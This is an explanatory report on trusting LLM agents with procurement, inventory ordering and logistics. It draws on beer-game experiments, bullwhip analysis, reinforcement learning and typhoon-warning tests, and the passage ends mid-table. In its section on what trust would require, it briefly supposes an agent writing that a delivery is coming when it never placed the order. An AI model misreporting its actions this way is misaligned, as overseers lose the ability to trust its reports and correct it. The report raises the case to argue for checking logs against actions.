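# Can LLM agents be trusted with procurement, operations and logistics, and where do they fail under supply disruption?

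## The basics of agents, authority and supply chains

A supply chain is the series of companies that make a product and move it to the people who buy it. Running one requires many small decisions about whom to buy from, how much to order, what to produce and which ship or truck to use. Software has made some of these decisions for decades, using formulas that people wrote. Companies are now beginning to hand some of them to LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that has tools and a goal and takes a series of actions, such as placing orders, rather than just answering questions.

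LLM agents are appealing partly because they can read. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) point out in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* that an ordering formula can use only numbers, whereas an agent can read a written typhoon warning and work out how much to change its orders. That freedom is also a risk, because a bad order can empty a supplier's shelves or fill a warehouse, and other companies then react to it. Whether a company can trust an agent therefore depends a good deal on how much the agent may do without asking, and on what happens when a port closes or sales double.

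### What the agents do

In procurement, or buying, agents choose suppliers, negotiate terms and place orders. Much of the work of choosing a supplier is finding out which prices are real. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) sets a test purchase in which the agent gets eight quotes from four suppliers. Four are current, two are out of date, one is a draft with a lower price, and one belongs to a different purchase. An agent that picks the lowest quote buys at a price the supplier never confirmed. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026).

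Operations covers stock, staffing and production. *Flowr* (2026) describes a set of agents for supermarket chains, one of which combines demand forecasts, delivery times and current stock into draft purchase orders. In factories, agents tend to work alongside the existing planning software. *APEX* (2026) surveys agents that pick a scheduling algorithm, write the rules for which job a machine takes next, or turn a typed request into steps on a simulated factory system. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) cites few staffing examples. One is an engine built by Li, Zhang and Mak-Hau, in which an LLM helps write the mathematical model behind a work schedule.

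Logistics means arranging transport, which involves booking carriers, planning routes, and rerouting when a road or port closes. Carriers can refuse loads when trucks are scarce, and *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) includes these refusals in its model of freight markets. A plan can also look finished but be unusable. In one route-planning benchmark that *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026) reviews, an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview delivered an answer 84% of the time but a valid plan only 69%.

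### Four degrees of authority

Suppose an agent works out that a shop needs 40 more cases of coffee. If it can only advise, it recommends the order, and a person decides whether to place it. If it acts after human approval, it prepares the order and sends it once a person agrees. If it acts alone within hard limits, it sends the order without review, as long as the order stays within limits enforced by software outside the model, such as a weekly budget. Under full autonomy, the agent runs the whole shop, including purchasing and pricing, and people step in rarely or only afterward. "Limited authority" means any level short of full autonomy.

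A spending limit is more reliable when it is enforced outside the model. An agent whose instructions tell it to stay under $5,000 may misread the limit or lose track of it, but a payment system that rejects any order above $5,000 works however badly the model reasons.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) instead sorts agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission. An observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Because the scale is based on the user's role, a spending cap would not by itself change an agent's level. That seems like an important omission for purchasing, since a cap is often the cheapest protection a company can add.

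Real systems mix the degrees, often within one purchase. Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement-agent company Lio, described a typical path in an interview reported by Bao Yilong in *a16z对话* (2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. At first a person confirms every round of a negotiation. As the customer gains confidence, the agent may negotiate alone on purchases worth thousands of dollars, and later tens or hundreds of thousands, while engineers stay involved in long-term contracts worth hundreds of millions. Keil is describing his own company's product, but his reasoning holds up because his customers had never negotiated purchases below about $50,000, so using even a mediocre agent there risks little.

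The boundaries can also be unclear. Flowr's ordering agent sends each draft order to a person for approval and, at the same time, to a second agent that deals with suppliers. This counts as acting after approval only if the second agent waits for the person's decision. Feng and colleagues also raise the problem of users who lose interest and approve without looking. A buyer who faces hundreds of sensible drafts has little reason to keep reading them.

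Experiments often remove these protections on purpose. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* leaves out the approval layers, cost databases and human sign-off that surround agents in real companies. Such a test measures the model alone, so a company that deploys the model with these protections may see much better or much worse results.

### The beer game and the order-up-to rule

Many experiments on ordering agents use the beer game, a classroom simulation that the MIT engineer Jay Forrester invented in the late 1950s. Four players, human or AI, each run one echelon (stage) of a beer supply chain made up of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week each player receives goods, ships what the stage below has ordered as far as stock allows, and decides only how much to order from the stage above. The factory brews its own supply. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and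 the players may not talk to each other. In the standard version, a case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs $1.00. The players all try to minimize the chain's total cost.

The lead time, which is the time between placing an order and receiving the goods, makes this hard. Goods that a player has ordered but not yet received are in the supply line. If stock runs out before they arrive, unfilled customer orders build up as a backlog. Players can hold safety stock, extra units that cover uncertainty in demand or supply, but they pay to hold it every week.

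A simple formula handles the game well. The order-up-to rule fixes a target and orders whatever brings the total back to it:

$$\text{order} = \text{target} - (\text{stock} - \text{backlog} + \text{supply line})$$

Joo and colleagues use a daily version of the game in which customers buy an average of 4 units a day and goods arrive four days after an order. Expected demand over those four days is 16 units, and 4 units of safety stock bring the target to 20. Under the rule, a retailer with 6 units in stock, 10 in the supply line and no backlog orders 20 − (6 + 10) = 4 units, which is one average day's sales. If the result is negative, the player orders nothing.

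An agent that counts only half of its supply line calculates 20 − (6 + 5) = 9 and orders more than twice as much as it should. If 4 units arrive and 4 sell the next day, the agent has 6 in stock and 15 on the way. That is already one more than the target, so it should order nothing. But because it still counts only half of the supply line, it calculates 20 − (6 + 7.5) = 6.5 and orders again.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues found in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an article for managers, that newer reasoning models often use the order-up-to rule without anyone suggesting it. A model can still apply the rule to the wrong numbers.

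### Why orders swing

People are bad at accounting for stock they have ordered but not yet received, known as the supply line. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987 working paper, published in a journal in 1989), Sterman had students and executives play the beer game, a supply chain simulation, and analyzed the 44 players whose records were accurate enough. Customer demand changed only once, rising from 4 cases a week to 8 in week 5, but factory orders climbed to an average peak of 32. Teams' costs averaged ten times what a well-tuned ordering rule would have achieved.

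Sterman then fitted a formula to each player's orders:

$$\text{order} = \text{expected demand} + \alpha\,(S' - \text{stock} - \beta \times \text{supply line})$$

Here $S'$ is the level the player aims for, $\alpha$ is the share of any gap that the player tries to close each week, and $\beta$ is the share of the supply line that the player counts. The best setting in Sterman's search was 1 for both, which amounts to the order-up-to rule when the demand forecast is steady. The players' average $\beta$ was 0.34, and only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds of the supply line. One factory manager with a $\beta$ of zero reordered two-thirds of the same shortage three weeks in a row before any beer arrived, and later had 69 cases in stock. Sterman compares this to a diner who is still hungry and orders another dinner each time the waiter walks past.

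Players who undercount goods in transit can still get their average order right by aiming for a lower $S'$. But after a jump in demand they order too much, because they keep ordering to fill a gap that those goods will soon fill.

In the bullwhip effect, order swings grow from each stage of a supply chain to the stage that supplies it. This happens in real companies as well as in classrooms. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, recounts how Procter & Gamble found that babies used Pampers at a steady rate, but distributors' orders varied a surprising amount and the company's own orders to suppliers such as 3M varied even more.

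Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, showed that rational buyers can produce the same swings without bad arithmetic. Their idealized buyer faces demand with no trend to forecast, a supplier that never runs short, no fixed cost per order and a constant price. This buyer does best by ordering up to a fixed target each period, so each order equals the last period's demand and swings pass up the chain without growing. If any one of those four conditions fails, orders swing more than sales.

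Demand forecasting is the cause that Lee and colleagues work out most fully. If high sales today suggest high sales tomorrow, a sensible buyer replaces what sold and also raises the target:

$$\text{order} = D_0 + \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho^{\nu+1})}{1-\rho}\,(D_0 - D_{-1})$$

$D_0$ is the latest demand, $D_{-1}$ is the demand before it, $\rho$ (between 0 and 1) measures how strongly demand carries over from one period to the next, and $\nu$ is the lead time. With $\rho = 0.5$, a jump in sales from 4 to 8 produces an order of 10 if there is no lead time, and almost 12 if the lead time is four periods. The supplier sees only the order and bases its forecast on it.

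The other operational causes need less mathematics:

- Order batching: buyers save on fees and freight by ordering rarely and in bulk, often all at the same time. Some manufacturers got over 70% of a month's orders in its last week.
- Price changes: buyers stock up when the price is low and then order little or nothing until they have run the stock down.
- Rationing: when a manufacturer runs short and shares out supply in proportion to orders, each buyer gains by asking for more than it needs.

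Lee and colleagues suspected that forecasting also explains part of what happens in the beer game, since the players don't know the pattern of demand. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested this by removing all four operational causes and telling everyone the distribution of customer demand. The swings persisted. So both explanations seem to be right, and they call for different remedies. A more careful model would count its supply line properly, but it would still amplify orders if it had to forecast from a customer's distorted orders, which sharing sales data would fix. Current models differ a lot in how much of their supply line they count. In Joo and colleagues' experiment, three models counted 47% to 90%, depending on the stage, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 counted 27% at most.

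### What a disruption adds

A supply disruption is an event that stops or slows supply, such as a fire, a port closure or a supplier's failure. It makes undercounting the supply line a bigger error, because late goods add to it. The retailer from before has 6 units in stock and 10 on the way. If all deliveries stop for three days while customers keep buying 4 a day, a retailer that follows the rule orders 4 each day and ends up with a backlog of 6 and a supply line of 22. The rule still gives an order of 20 − (−6 + 22) = 4. An agent that counts half of the supply line would order 15, which is 11 too many, compared with 5 too many before the stoppage.

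The operational causes get worse as well. Longer lead times increase the overshoot in Lee and colleagues' forecasting formula, and a real shortage leads sellers to ration, which gives buyers a reason to inflate their orders. Sellers can weaken that incentive by allocating scarce products according to past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers, so that a buyer gains nothing from an inflated order.

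People over-order in a shortage even when they aren't competing with anyone for supply. Sterman and Dogan (2015), in *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, ran a beer game in which each supplier had only one customer and every player knew that customer demand was constant, so no one could gain by hoarding. Yet Sterman reports in *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper* that 22% of the players placed orders more than 25 times customer demand. A few players ordered slightly too much, their suppliers ran out, deliveries ran late, and worried customers ordered more. All of that beer eventually arrived. Much of the cost of a disruption can therefore come after supply has returned, and a test that stops at that point will miss it.

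### What trust would require

Low average cost is the most obvious requirement for trusting an agent with a supply chain, and the easiest to measure in a simulation. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, argue that it is not enough. If one agent costs $1,000 in every run, and another costs $600 in 29 runs out of 30 and $9,000 in the other, the second is cheaper on average, at $880, but a small company might not survive the $9,000 run. A trustworthy agent must therefore also produce few very bad outcomes.

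An agent should also make similar decisions in similar conditions. An order-up-to formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but a language model may not. Small differences between runs can grow along the chain and over time, a pattern that Long and colleagues call agent bullwhip. Even if a buyer's orders are right on average, its suppliers have to hold extra stock when those orders are unpredictable.

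An agent also has to follow rules, such as staying within budget, buying from approved suppliers and getting sign-off where the company requires it. Hard limits outside the agent can enforce some of these rules. A budget cap also reduces the worst over-orders, regardless of the model's reasoning.

The last requirement is that the agent report honestly to the people in charge, which a spending cap can't ensure. A person who approves orders relies on the agent's explanation of why each order makes sense, and a person who only observes has little besides the agent's account and the logs. If the agent writes that a delivery is on its way when it never placed the order, the observer may not find out until stock runs out. Adding up costs isn't enough to catch false reports, so somebody has to compare what the agent wrote with what it did.

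## Ordering experiments in normal trading

An agent that orders badly in normal trading is unlikely to cope with a disruption, so the beer game with uninterrupted supply is a sensible first test. Long and colleagues ran it with an LLM agent at each of the four echelons, all using the same model. Each week an agent read its stock, its backlog, its latest incoming order, its own previous order and its latest delivery, then replied with an order quantity. Customer demand rose from 4 cases a week to 8 in week 5, as in Sterman's experiment. The researchers ran each set-up 30 times and compared the costs with those of 12 teams of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people, who had played under the same conditions.

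### Agents against students

The cheapest chain ran on Qwen-3 4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. With customer demand shared along the chain and a cap on each agent's budget, it cost an average of 652 over 20 weeks, 80% less than the students' average of 3,207. The same chain cost 728 without either aid, so most of the gap came from the model. GPT-5 mini's chain cost 2,142 without either aid. Older models did much worse than the students, with GPT-4o mini costing 7,093 and Llama 3.3 70B costing 11,743. Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

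The paper's main text names Qwen-3 4B as the best performer and credits its success to reasoning, but the appendix labels the same results Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an older model without built-in reasoning. If the appendix is right, the study's best result is evidence against the idea that reasoning ability matters most.

The students' average is also a poor benchmark, because a few disastrous games pull it far above what a typical team paid. The 11 teams' 20-week costs ranged from 695.5 to 8,784.5, with a median of 1,735. Long and colleagues excluded a twelfth team because its cost reached 208,920. Seven teams had lower costs than both GPT-5 mini's average and the 2,080 of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model. Both models got below the median once they had shared demand data and a budget cap. Only one team beat Qwen's 728, and none beat 652. The paper's claim of "above-human performance" therefore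 holds for Qwen, but without aids the other two models beat the human average mostly by avoiding results as bad as the worst human games.

Averages also hide how much the agents vary. These are the results of a longer, 25-week game without aids:

| Model | Mean cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
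| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

Demand, prompts and rules were identical in every run, yet GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick each had a run that cost more than twice its average. Every model in the study dates from 2025 or before, so the table is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is today. The student teams varied even more, with a standard deviation of about 90% of the mean among the 11 left in the 20-week comparison, but each team was made up of different people, while an agent's runs all used the same model.

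### Agent bullwhip

To measure agent bullwhip, Long and colleagues compared the orders that an echelon placed in the same week of different runs. If $q_{k,t}^{(r)}$ is the order that echelon $k$ places in week $t$ of run $r$, the ratio between neighboring echelons is

$$\Psi_k(t) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_r\big(q_{k,t}^{(r)}\big)}{\operatorname{Var}_r\big(q_{k-1,t}^{(r)}\big)}$$

Here $\operatorname{Var}_r$ is the variance across runs, and echelon $k-1$ is the customer of echelon $k$. A ratio above 1 is agent bullwhip. Suppose that in week 15 of three runs the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases, and the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. Both average 8, but the variances are 1 and 16, so the ratio is 16. Agent bullwhip can also build up over time within a single echelon:

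$$\Phi_k(t) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_r\big(q_{k,t+1}^{(r)}\big)}{\operatorname{Var}_r\big(q_{k,t}^{(r)}\big)}$$

If this ratio is above 1, the runs are drifting apart.

The Qwen chains showed both patterns. In week 15, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The distributor's orders also varied more between runs as the weeks went by. One extra case ordered in week 3 changes the stock and the supply line in later weeks, and those numbers go into the agent's later prompts, so a small difference can grow from week to week.

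In real trading demand changes too, so Long and colleagues split the variance of an order in two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(q_{k,t}) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[q_{k,t}\mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon(q_{k,t}\mid D)\big]$$

$D$ is the path of customer demand, and $\epsilon$ is the randomness in the agents' decisions. The first term measures how much the average order, taken over many runs of each demand path, differs from path to path. The second measures how much orders vary between runs of the same demand path, averaged over all paths. The usual remedies for the bullwhip effect, such as sharing sales data, mainly reduce the first term.

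The 30 repeated runs all used one demand path, so the first term was already zero. But demand on that path doubles in week 5, and the agents might have reacted to the jump in different ways. The team therefore ran the chain again with demand fixed at 4 cases every week. A sensible agent would settle on ordering 4. The orders still spread out, especially at the upstream echelons and in later weeks, so the agents can create instability even when demand doesn't change.

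A simplified model in the same paper shows how far a little randomness can go. Each agent follows an order-up-to rule, but its target wobbles from week to week with variance $\sigma^2$. An agent that raises its target by 5 for a single week orders 5 too many and then 5 too few, so each wobble affects two orders and their variance is $2\sigma^2$. The next echelon treats those orders as demand and adds a wobble of its own. At echelon $k$ the variance is at least

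$$2\sigma^2\,(1+\Gamma+\dots+\Gamma^{k-1}), \qquad \Gamma = 1+2\theta\lambda+\frac{2\theta^2\lambda^2}{2-\lambda}$$

where $\theta$ is the number of weeks of expected demand that the target covers and $\lambda$ is the weight of the latest order in the forecast. With $\theta = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, $\Gamma$ is 2.6, and the factory's orders vary about 28 times as much as the retailer's, at a minimum. Even if forecasts hardly move and $\Gamma$ is close to 1, the wobbles of four echelons add up to four times the retailer's variance. The model lets orders go negative and assumes that each wobble is independent of the others, which is doubtful for four copies of the same LLM, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

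### Why majority votes did not help

Long and colleagues tried a common way to reduce randomness, sampling each order 10 times, and then 100 times, and taking the most frequent answer. The orders still varied widely between runs, and some were still extreme. Taking the median instead gave similar results.

Their explanation is that the model has no stable ordering policy and repeats the same errors, such as overreacting to a backlog or ignoring the supply line. This explanation is incomplete, because a model that made the same mistake every time would place the same bad orders in every run, so its costs would be high but wouldn't vary. Runs can diverge only if the vote comes out differently, which happens when several orders are almost equally popular. If 36% of a model's answers are 8 cases and 34% are 12, a vote of 100 will pick 12 quite often. A run that orders 12 then has different stock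 from a run that orders 8, so the agents face different ordering decisions from then on. This is consistent with the simplified model, where voting reduces $\sigma^2$ but the remainder still grows as it moves up the supply chain.

### What agents are told

Telling all four agents what customers bought that week lowered costs for every model, by 7% for Qwen, 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38% for GPT-4o mini. Giving them five weeks of demand history with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's cost by 69%, but the newer models did worse with it than with the current week's demand alone. Long and colleagues report that sharing stock levels or supply lines helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

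Another beer-game experiment found the opposite on that last point. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek and GPT agents through 32 games of 20 rounds for each set-up, with random customer demand between 0 and 8. Orders swung less in every set-up when all agents could see the stock and backlog at all four echelons. The chain's cost fell from 567 to 412 with GPT-5 and from 487 to 407 with DeepSeek-R1.

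The prompts may explain the clash. Agents that didn't share data were told to decide only from their own situation, while agents that did were told to use the data to make "globally optimal decisions". The agents that shared data therefore had a different goal as well as more information, and the experiment can't show which of the two lowered the cost.

Companies rarely want to share data with their whole supply chain. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested sharing between only two neighboring echelons, using DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 2.5-32B and Llama 3.1-8B. This steadied orders about as much as sharing with everyone, so two companies that trust each other may not need the rest of the chain to take part.

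The wording of the goal also affects costs. Long and colleagues replaced an instruction to minimize total costs with one to minimize the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, which is nearly the same thing. Costs fell by 44% for GPT-4o mini and 33% for GPT-4.1 mini. The paper calls the effect on more advanced models negligible, but its appendix shows that GPT-5 mini's cost rose by 22%, from 2,142 to 2,620, and Qwen's rose by 70%, from 728 to 1,236, while Llama 4 Maverick's fell by 15%. Qwen's increase was ten times as large as the reduction it got from sharing demand data.

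### Training agents on the game

Since votes didn't produce a steady policy, Long and colleagues changed the model itself through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program scores what a model does and makes high-scoring behavior more likely. They used a method called group relative policy optimization. In each training step, the model plays a batch of complete games. For each order, the program adds up the costs from that week to the end of the game and compares the total with those for the same echelon and week in the other games:

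$$\text{advantage} = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here $r$ is the negative of the later cost, so an order that led to lower costs than usual gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely. All four echelons train one shared model, and each then runs its own copy, which receives only local information. In training, weekly demand varied randomly around averages between 5 and 20 cases. The test used the standard jump in weekly demand from 4 to 8 cases.

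Training cut Qwen-3 4B's mean cost over 25 weeks from 1,585 to 952, and the cost of its worst run from 2,847 to 1,353. The standard deviation fell from 26% to 13% of the mean, and after training no echelon ordered 100 cases or more. Even the trained chain's worst run was cheaper than the best 25-week game by a student team, which cost 1,582.5. This is the study's strongest result, and it shows that training could remove much of the randomness. Neither the training nor the test included an interruption in supply.

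The researchers also trained a separate model for each echelon on that echelon's costs alone. The models still placed extreme orders, and the chain's costs were higher than with no training. The researchers conclude that good training depends on cost information from the whole chain.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the successful training also scored each agent on its own echelon's costs. This scheme worked best of the four tested, and the main results use it. The successful training differed in that a single model learned from the experience of all four echelons. Independent companies may therefore need to share a model and the order records to train it, which is hardly easier to arrange than sharing costs.

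### Biases that agents share with people

Jiang and colleagues also found that their agents undercounted the supply line, as Sterman's players did. They estimated how much each agent cut its order for every extra case in stock and for every extra case on the way. In every set-up, the cut was smaller for cases on the way. This supports what Long and colleagues suspected about their own agents, though Joo and colleagues found that more recent models count much more of the supply line in some cases.

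Orders from a simple formula that follows recent demand showed no significant bullwhip effect and no undercounting. Jiang and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer LLMs, because they want stand-ins for human subjects and the formula doesn't make human mistakes. A company that just wants its orders placed well should prefer the formula.

Both research groups found that supply chains run by stronger models usually had lower costs. In the all-DeepSeek chains, replacing the base model V3 with the reasoning model R1 cut the cost from 751 to 487. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 cut the cost from 642 to 567. But a single stronger agent at the wholesaler, distributor or factory lowered its own cost while raising the cost of the whole chain.

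Jiang and colleagues call this self-interested behavior. It might be simpler than that, since the prompt told each agent to minimize cost and to look only at its own echelon. Upgrading two neighbors that shared data worked better in the team's experiment on partial sharing, where two stronger agents made a Llama chain about as steady as one run entirely by Qwen. (A third paper, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains*, is a short version of the first experiment and adds no separate evidence.)

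Jiang and colleagues describe LLM agents as steadier than people, whereas Long and colleagues consider them too unreliable to deploy without safeguards. Both can be right, because agents can be steadier than people on average and still be too erratic for a supplier to plan around. In the human data that Jiang and colleagues used, the average order variance was 8,434 in one laboratory and 1,148 in another, against 29 to 58 for the agents. The medians were much closer, at 20 and 31 for people and 12 to 23 for agents. As with the Georgia Tech students, a typical person did about as well as an agent, but a few people did far worse.

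Some experiments leave out the chain and test a single buyer. In the newsvendor problem, a seller decides how many newspapers to buy before knowing how many customers will come, and unsold copies are worthless. The best order is large enough to cover demand with a probability of

$$\text{critical ratio} = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}$$

where $c_u$ is the profit lost on a missed sale and $c_o$ is the loss on an unsold copy. If a paper costs $3 and sells for $12, the ratio is 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75, so the seller should buy enough to satisfy everyone on three days out of four. People tend to order too close to average demand.

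Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, gave this problem to five models and measured the same bias with a number $\alpha$:

$$q = \mu + (1-\alpha)(q^* - \mu)$$

Here $q$ is the model's order, $\mu$ is average demand and $q^*$ is the best order. $\alpha$ is 0 if the model places the best order and 1 if it orders the average. GPT-4.1 scored 0.405, GPT-4o scored about 1, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375. If average demand were 50 and the best order 75, those models would order about 65, 50 and 41, so DeepSeek-V3 would order less than the average when it should order more. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no such bias. A prompt that encouraged slower reflection lowered Qwen-2.5-72B's score from 0.70 to 0.255.

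Doing well as a lone buyer did not mean doing well in a supply chain. In the beer game, all five models amplified swings in orders, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite most of all. Information about partners reduced the swings, which again agrees with Jiang and his co-authors, but GPT-4o responded by copying its partners' orders. GPT-4o had the second-lowest cost of the five in the beer game, where lead times were fixed, but the highest in a task where delivery times varied at random. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models find uncertain timing harder than uncertain quantities. If they are right, a good beer-game score is weak evidence of how an agent will handle late deliveries.

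Published bias scores are not very dependable, either. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) ran a similar test over many rounds with GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B and found that models chase recent demand more than people do, while Zhao and colleagues found that models chase it less. GPT-4o was nearly optimal in Liu, Chen and Zhong's study but among the most biased in Zhao and colleagues'. Differences in prompts or model versions could explain the conflict, but if so, a company can't rely on either result and has to test the exact set-up it plans to use.

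Liu and colleagues also report that the biases persisted when they gave the models the formula for the optimal order. Putting the formula in a prompt is evidently less reliable than having ordinary software calculate the order.

### A formula as the yardstick

Long and colleagues compared their agents with students but not with an order-up-to rule. Students are a fair proxy for managers, as the paper argues from earlier beer-game research. But many companies already use software to calculate routine orders, so the agent would often replace a formula rather than a person. Beating people in this game is also a weak test, because Sterman's players incurred ten times the costs of a well-tuned rule.

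Joo and colleagues tested an order-up-to rule in almost the same game that Jiang and his co-authors used for their agents, with the same range of demand, starting stock and costs per case, so the results can be roughly compared. The rule cost 593 over 40 days in normal weather, or about 15 a day. Jiang's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 chains cost 24 to 28 a round, and about 20 with shared data. The games differ in length, and the rule had an advantage because its targets were tuned to this demand, but the gap is large.

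Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Under normal conditions, the four that Joo and colleagues tested incurred costs 4% to 77% higher than the rule did. On average, their orders also varied less than customer demand at every echelon, so the large swings in older models' orders may be disappearing. However, for routine orders of a product with predictable demand, these experiments give a company no reason to replace a working formula with an LLM agent. Any advantage would have to come from information that the formula can't use.

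## Experiments with a warning before the disruption

A few disruptions come with a warning, such as a typhoon that forecasters can follow for days before it reaches a port. A warning might give an LLM agent an advantage over an ordering formula. Joo and colleagues tested this in a version of the beer game with a port in the middle of the supply chain. The warnings raised average costs in all four chains run by LLM agents, although the increase in two of them could be due to chance. The warnings didn't measurably help even when the port really closed.

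### How the typhoon test works

Goods travel from an overseas factory through the port to an importer, then to a wholesaler and a retailer. Each turn is one day. Customers buy 4 units a day on average, and the four-day lead time is made up of two days for an order to reach the supplier and two days for shipping. The storm follows a fixed timetable:

- Day 11: a first warning gives a 50% chance that the port will close for about three days.
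- Day 15: an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%.
- Day 16: the port authority announces whether the port will close.
- Days 17 to 19: if the port closes, no cargo gets through.
- Day 20: the port reopens but releases at most 5 units a day, so the 12 waiting units take until about day 31 to clear.

Real storms do close ports for this long. Joo and colleagues matched satellite records of ship arrivals at 136 ports with 240 storms from 2019 to 2025. Arrivals fell sharply in 46% of the cases where a storm passed within 400 km. Ports lost the equivalent of 1.8 days of normal traffic in the median disruption and more than three days in about one in ten, so the simulated closure is bad but not extreme. Typhoon Dolphin in August 2026 was similar. *Typhoon Dolphin Hits Japan's Okinawa, China Shuts ports Ahead Of Landfall* (Sugiyama and Baptista, 2026) reported the closures on August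 8. *台风“白海豚”过境后 宁波舟山港生产作业有序恢复* (魏, 2026) reported that the first large container ship to return to Ningbo-Zhoushan docked on the evening of August 10.

To measure what the warning was worth, the researchers also ran every chain without one. The port was just as likely to close, but the agents found out only on day 16. The value of the warning is the difference in expected cost:

$$V = E[\text{cost without warning}] - E[\text{cost with warning}]$$

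The expected cost weights the cost of each possible course of the storm by its probability. The update gives a 70% chance of closure in 50 out of 100 cases, and the port closes in 35 of those 50, so the update is accurate. Such a warning could never raise a perfectly rational buyer's expected cost, because the buyer could ignore it.

Two of the four models came from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol). In each chain, one model ran all four echelons as separate agents. Each agent saw its own stock, backlog, supply line and past orders, and every warning so far. The prompt showed where the port was and told each agent to minimize the total cost of all four companies. Each model faced the same ten sequences of random customer demand. When an agent's prompt was identical in two versions of the storm, the researchers reused its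 first answer. Runs with and without a warning were identical until day 11, so chance differences before then can't explain the results.

### How much extra stock is worth having

Joo and colleagues needed a yardstick for a sensible reaction, so they added a buffer to the order-up-to rule. If the port closes for three days, the importer misses 3 × 4 = 12 units. Under a 50% warning, its expected loss is

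$$p \times D \times \mu = 0.5 \times 3 \times 4 = 6 \text{ units}$$

where $p$ is the probability of a closure, $D$ is its length in days and $\mu$ is average daily demand. The importer raises its target from 20 units to 26. It orders 6 extra units on day 11, and from day 12 it goes back to replacing what it ships. On day 15 the buffer changes to 8.4 units under a 70% warning or 3.6 under a 30% warning. The other three echelons keep their normal targets.

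The researchers tested buffers of different sizes on 1,000 demand paths. A buffer of half the expected loss worked best, lowering the expected cost by 6.3 per run. A buffer equal to the full expected loss raised it by 0.9, and one four times that size raised it by 110.9.

When the port closes after a 70% update, the full buffer saves a net 12.5, compared with 16.5 for half the buffer. The full buffer cuts backlog costs at the retailer, wholesaler and importer by 41.9, but those three pay 16.0 more to hold stock, and the factory pays 13.4 more, mostly because it can't fill the importer's extra orders at once. If the port stays open after a 70% update, the full buffer saves nothing and costs 18.0.

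Timing is a large part of the problem. An order placed on day 12 arrives on day 16, the last day before the closure, while an order placed on day 13 gets stuck. That leaves the importer two days for useful extra orders, and the update on day 15 can only help it decide whether to stop. Even an order placed on day 11 may be late, because the factory keeps only 2 units of safety stock and needs three days to make more. A unit that it has to produce first would reach the port around day 18.

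Stocking up at every echelon is much worse. When all four add the full buffer, they try to add 24 units in total against an expected loss of 6, and the warning raises the expected cost by 62.8. The retailer orders extra from the wholesaler, which passes that order on and adds its own, so the importer has to ship out stock just before its supply stops. When the port closed after a 70% update, stocking up at every echelon cut the retailer's backlog from 65.7 to 38.0 unit-days (one unit-day is one unit owed for one day) but raised the importer's from 107.9 to 146.6. Holding costs also rose by 65.1 at the retailer and the factory. No buffer size tested made stocking up at every echelon worthwhile.

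Even the best response to these warnings saves very little, so a company that ignored them would lose almost nothing. A closure raises the rule's cost from 593.8 to 709.3, so a storm with a 50% chance of closing the port adds 57.7 to the expected cost. The half-size buffer recovers about a tenth of that, or 1% of the chain's total cost. Joo and colleagues repeated the test in eight other settings, such as a faster or slower recovery or higher backlog costs. The best buffer was always a quarter or half of the expected loss, and it never saved more than 14.2.

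### What the four models did

The table compares the chains on the ten demand paths. Extra orders are the total units that the four echelons ordered from day 11 to day 15 when the update raised the risk to 70%, minus what they ordered on those days without a warning. A unit that the importer orders and the factory then makes counts twice.

| Chain | Normal-weather cost compared with the rule | Extra orders | Change in expected cost from the warning | Share of the loss from false alarms |
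| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order-up-to rule, half buffer | – | 7.0 | −7.8 | – |
| Order-up-to rule, full buffer | – | 14.0 | −2.0 | – |
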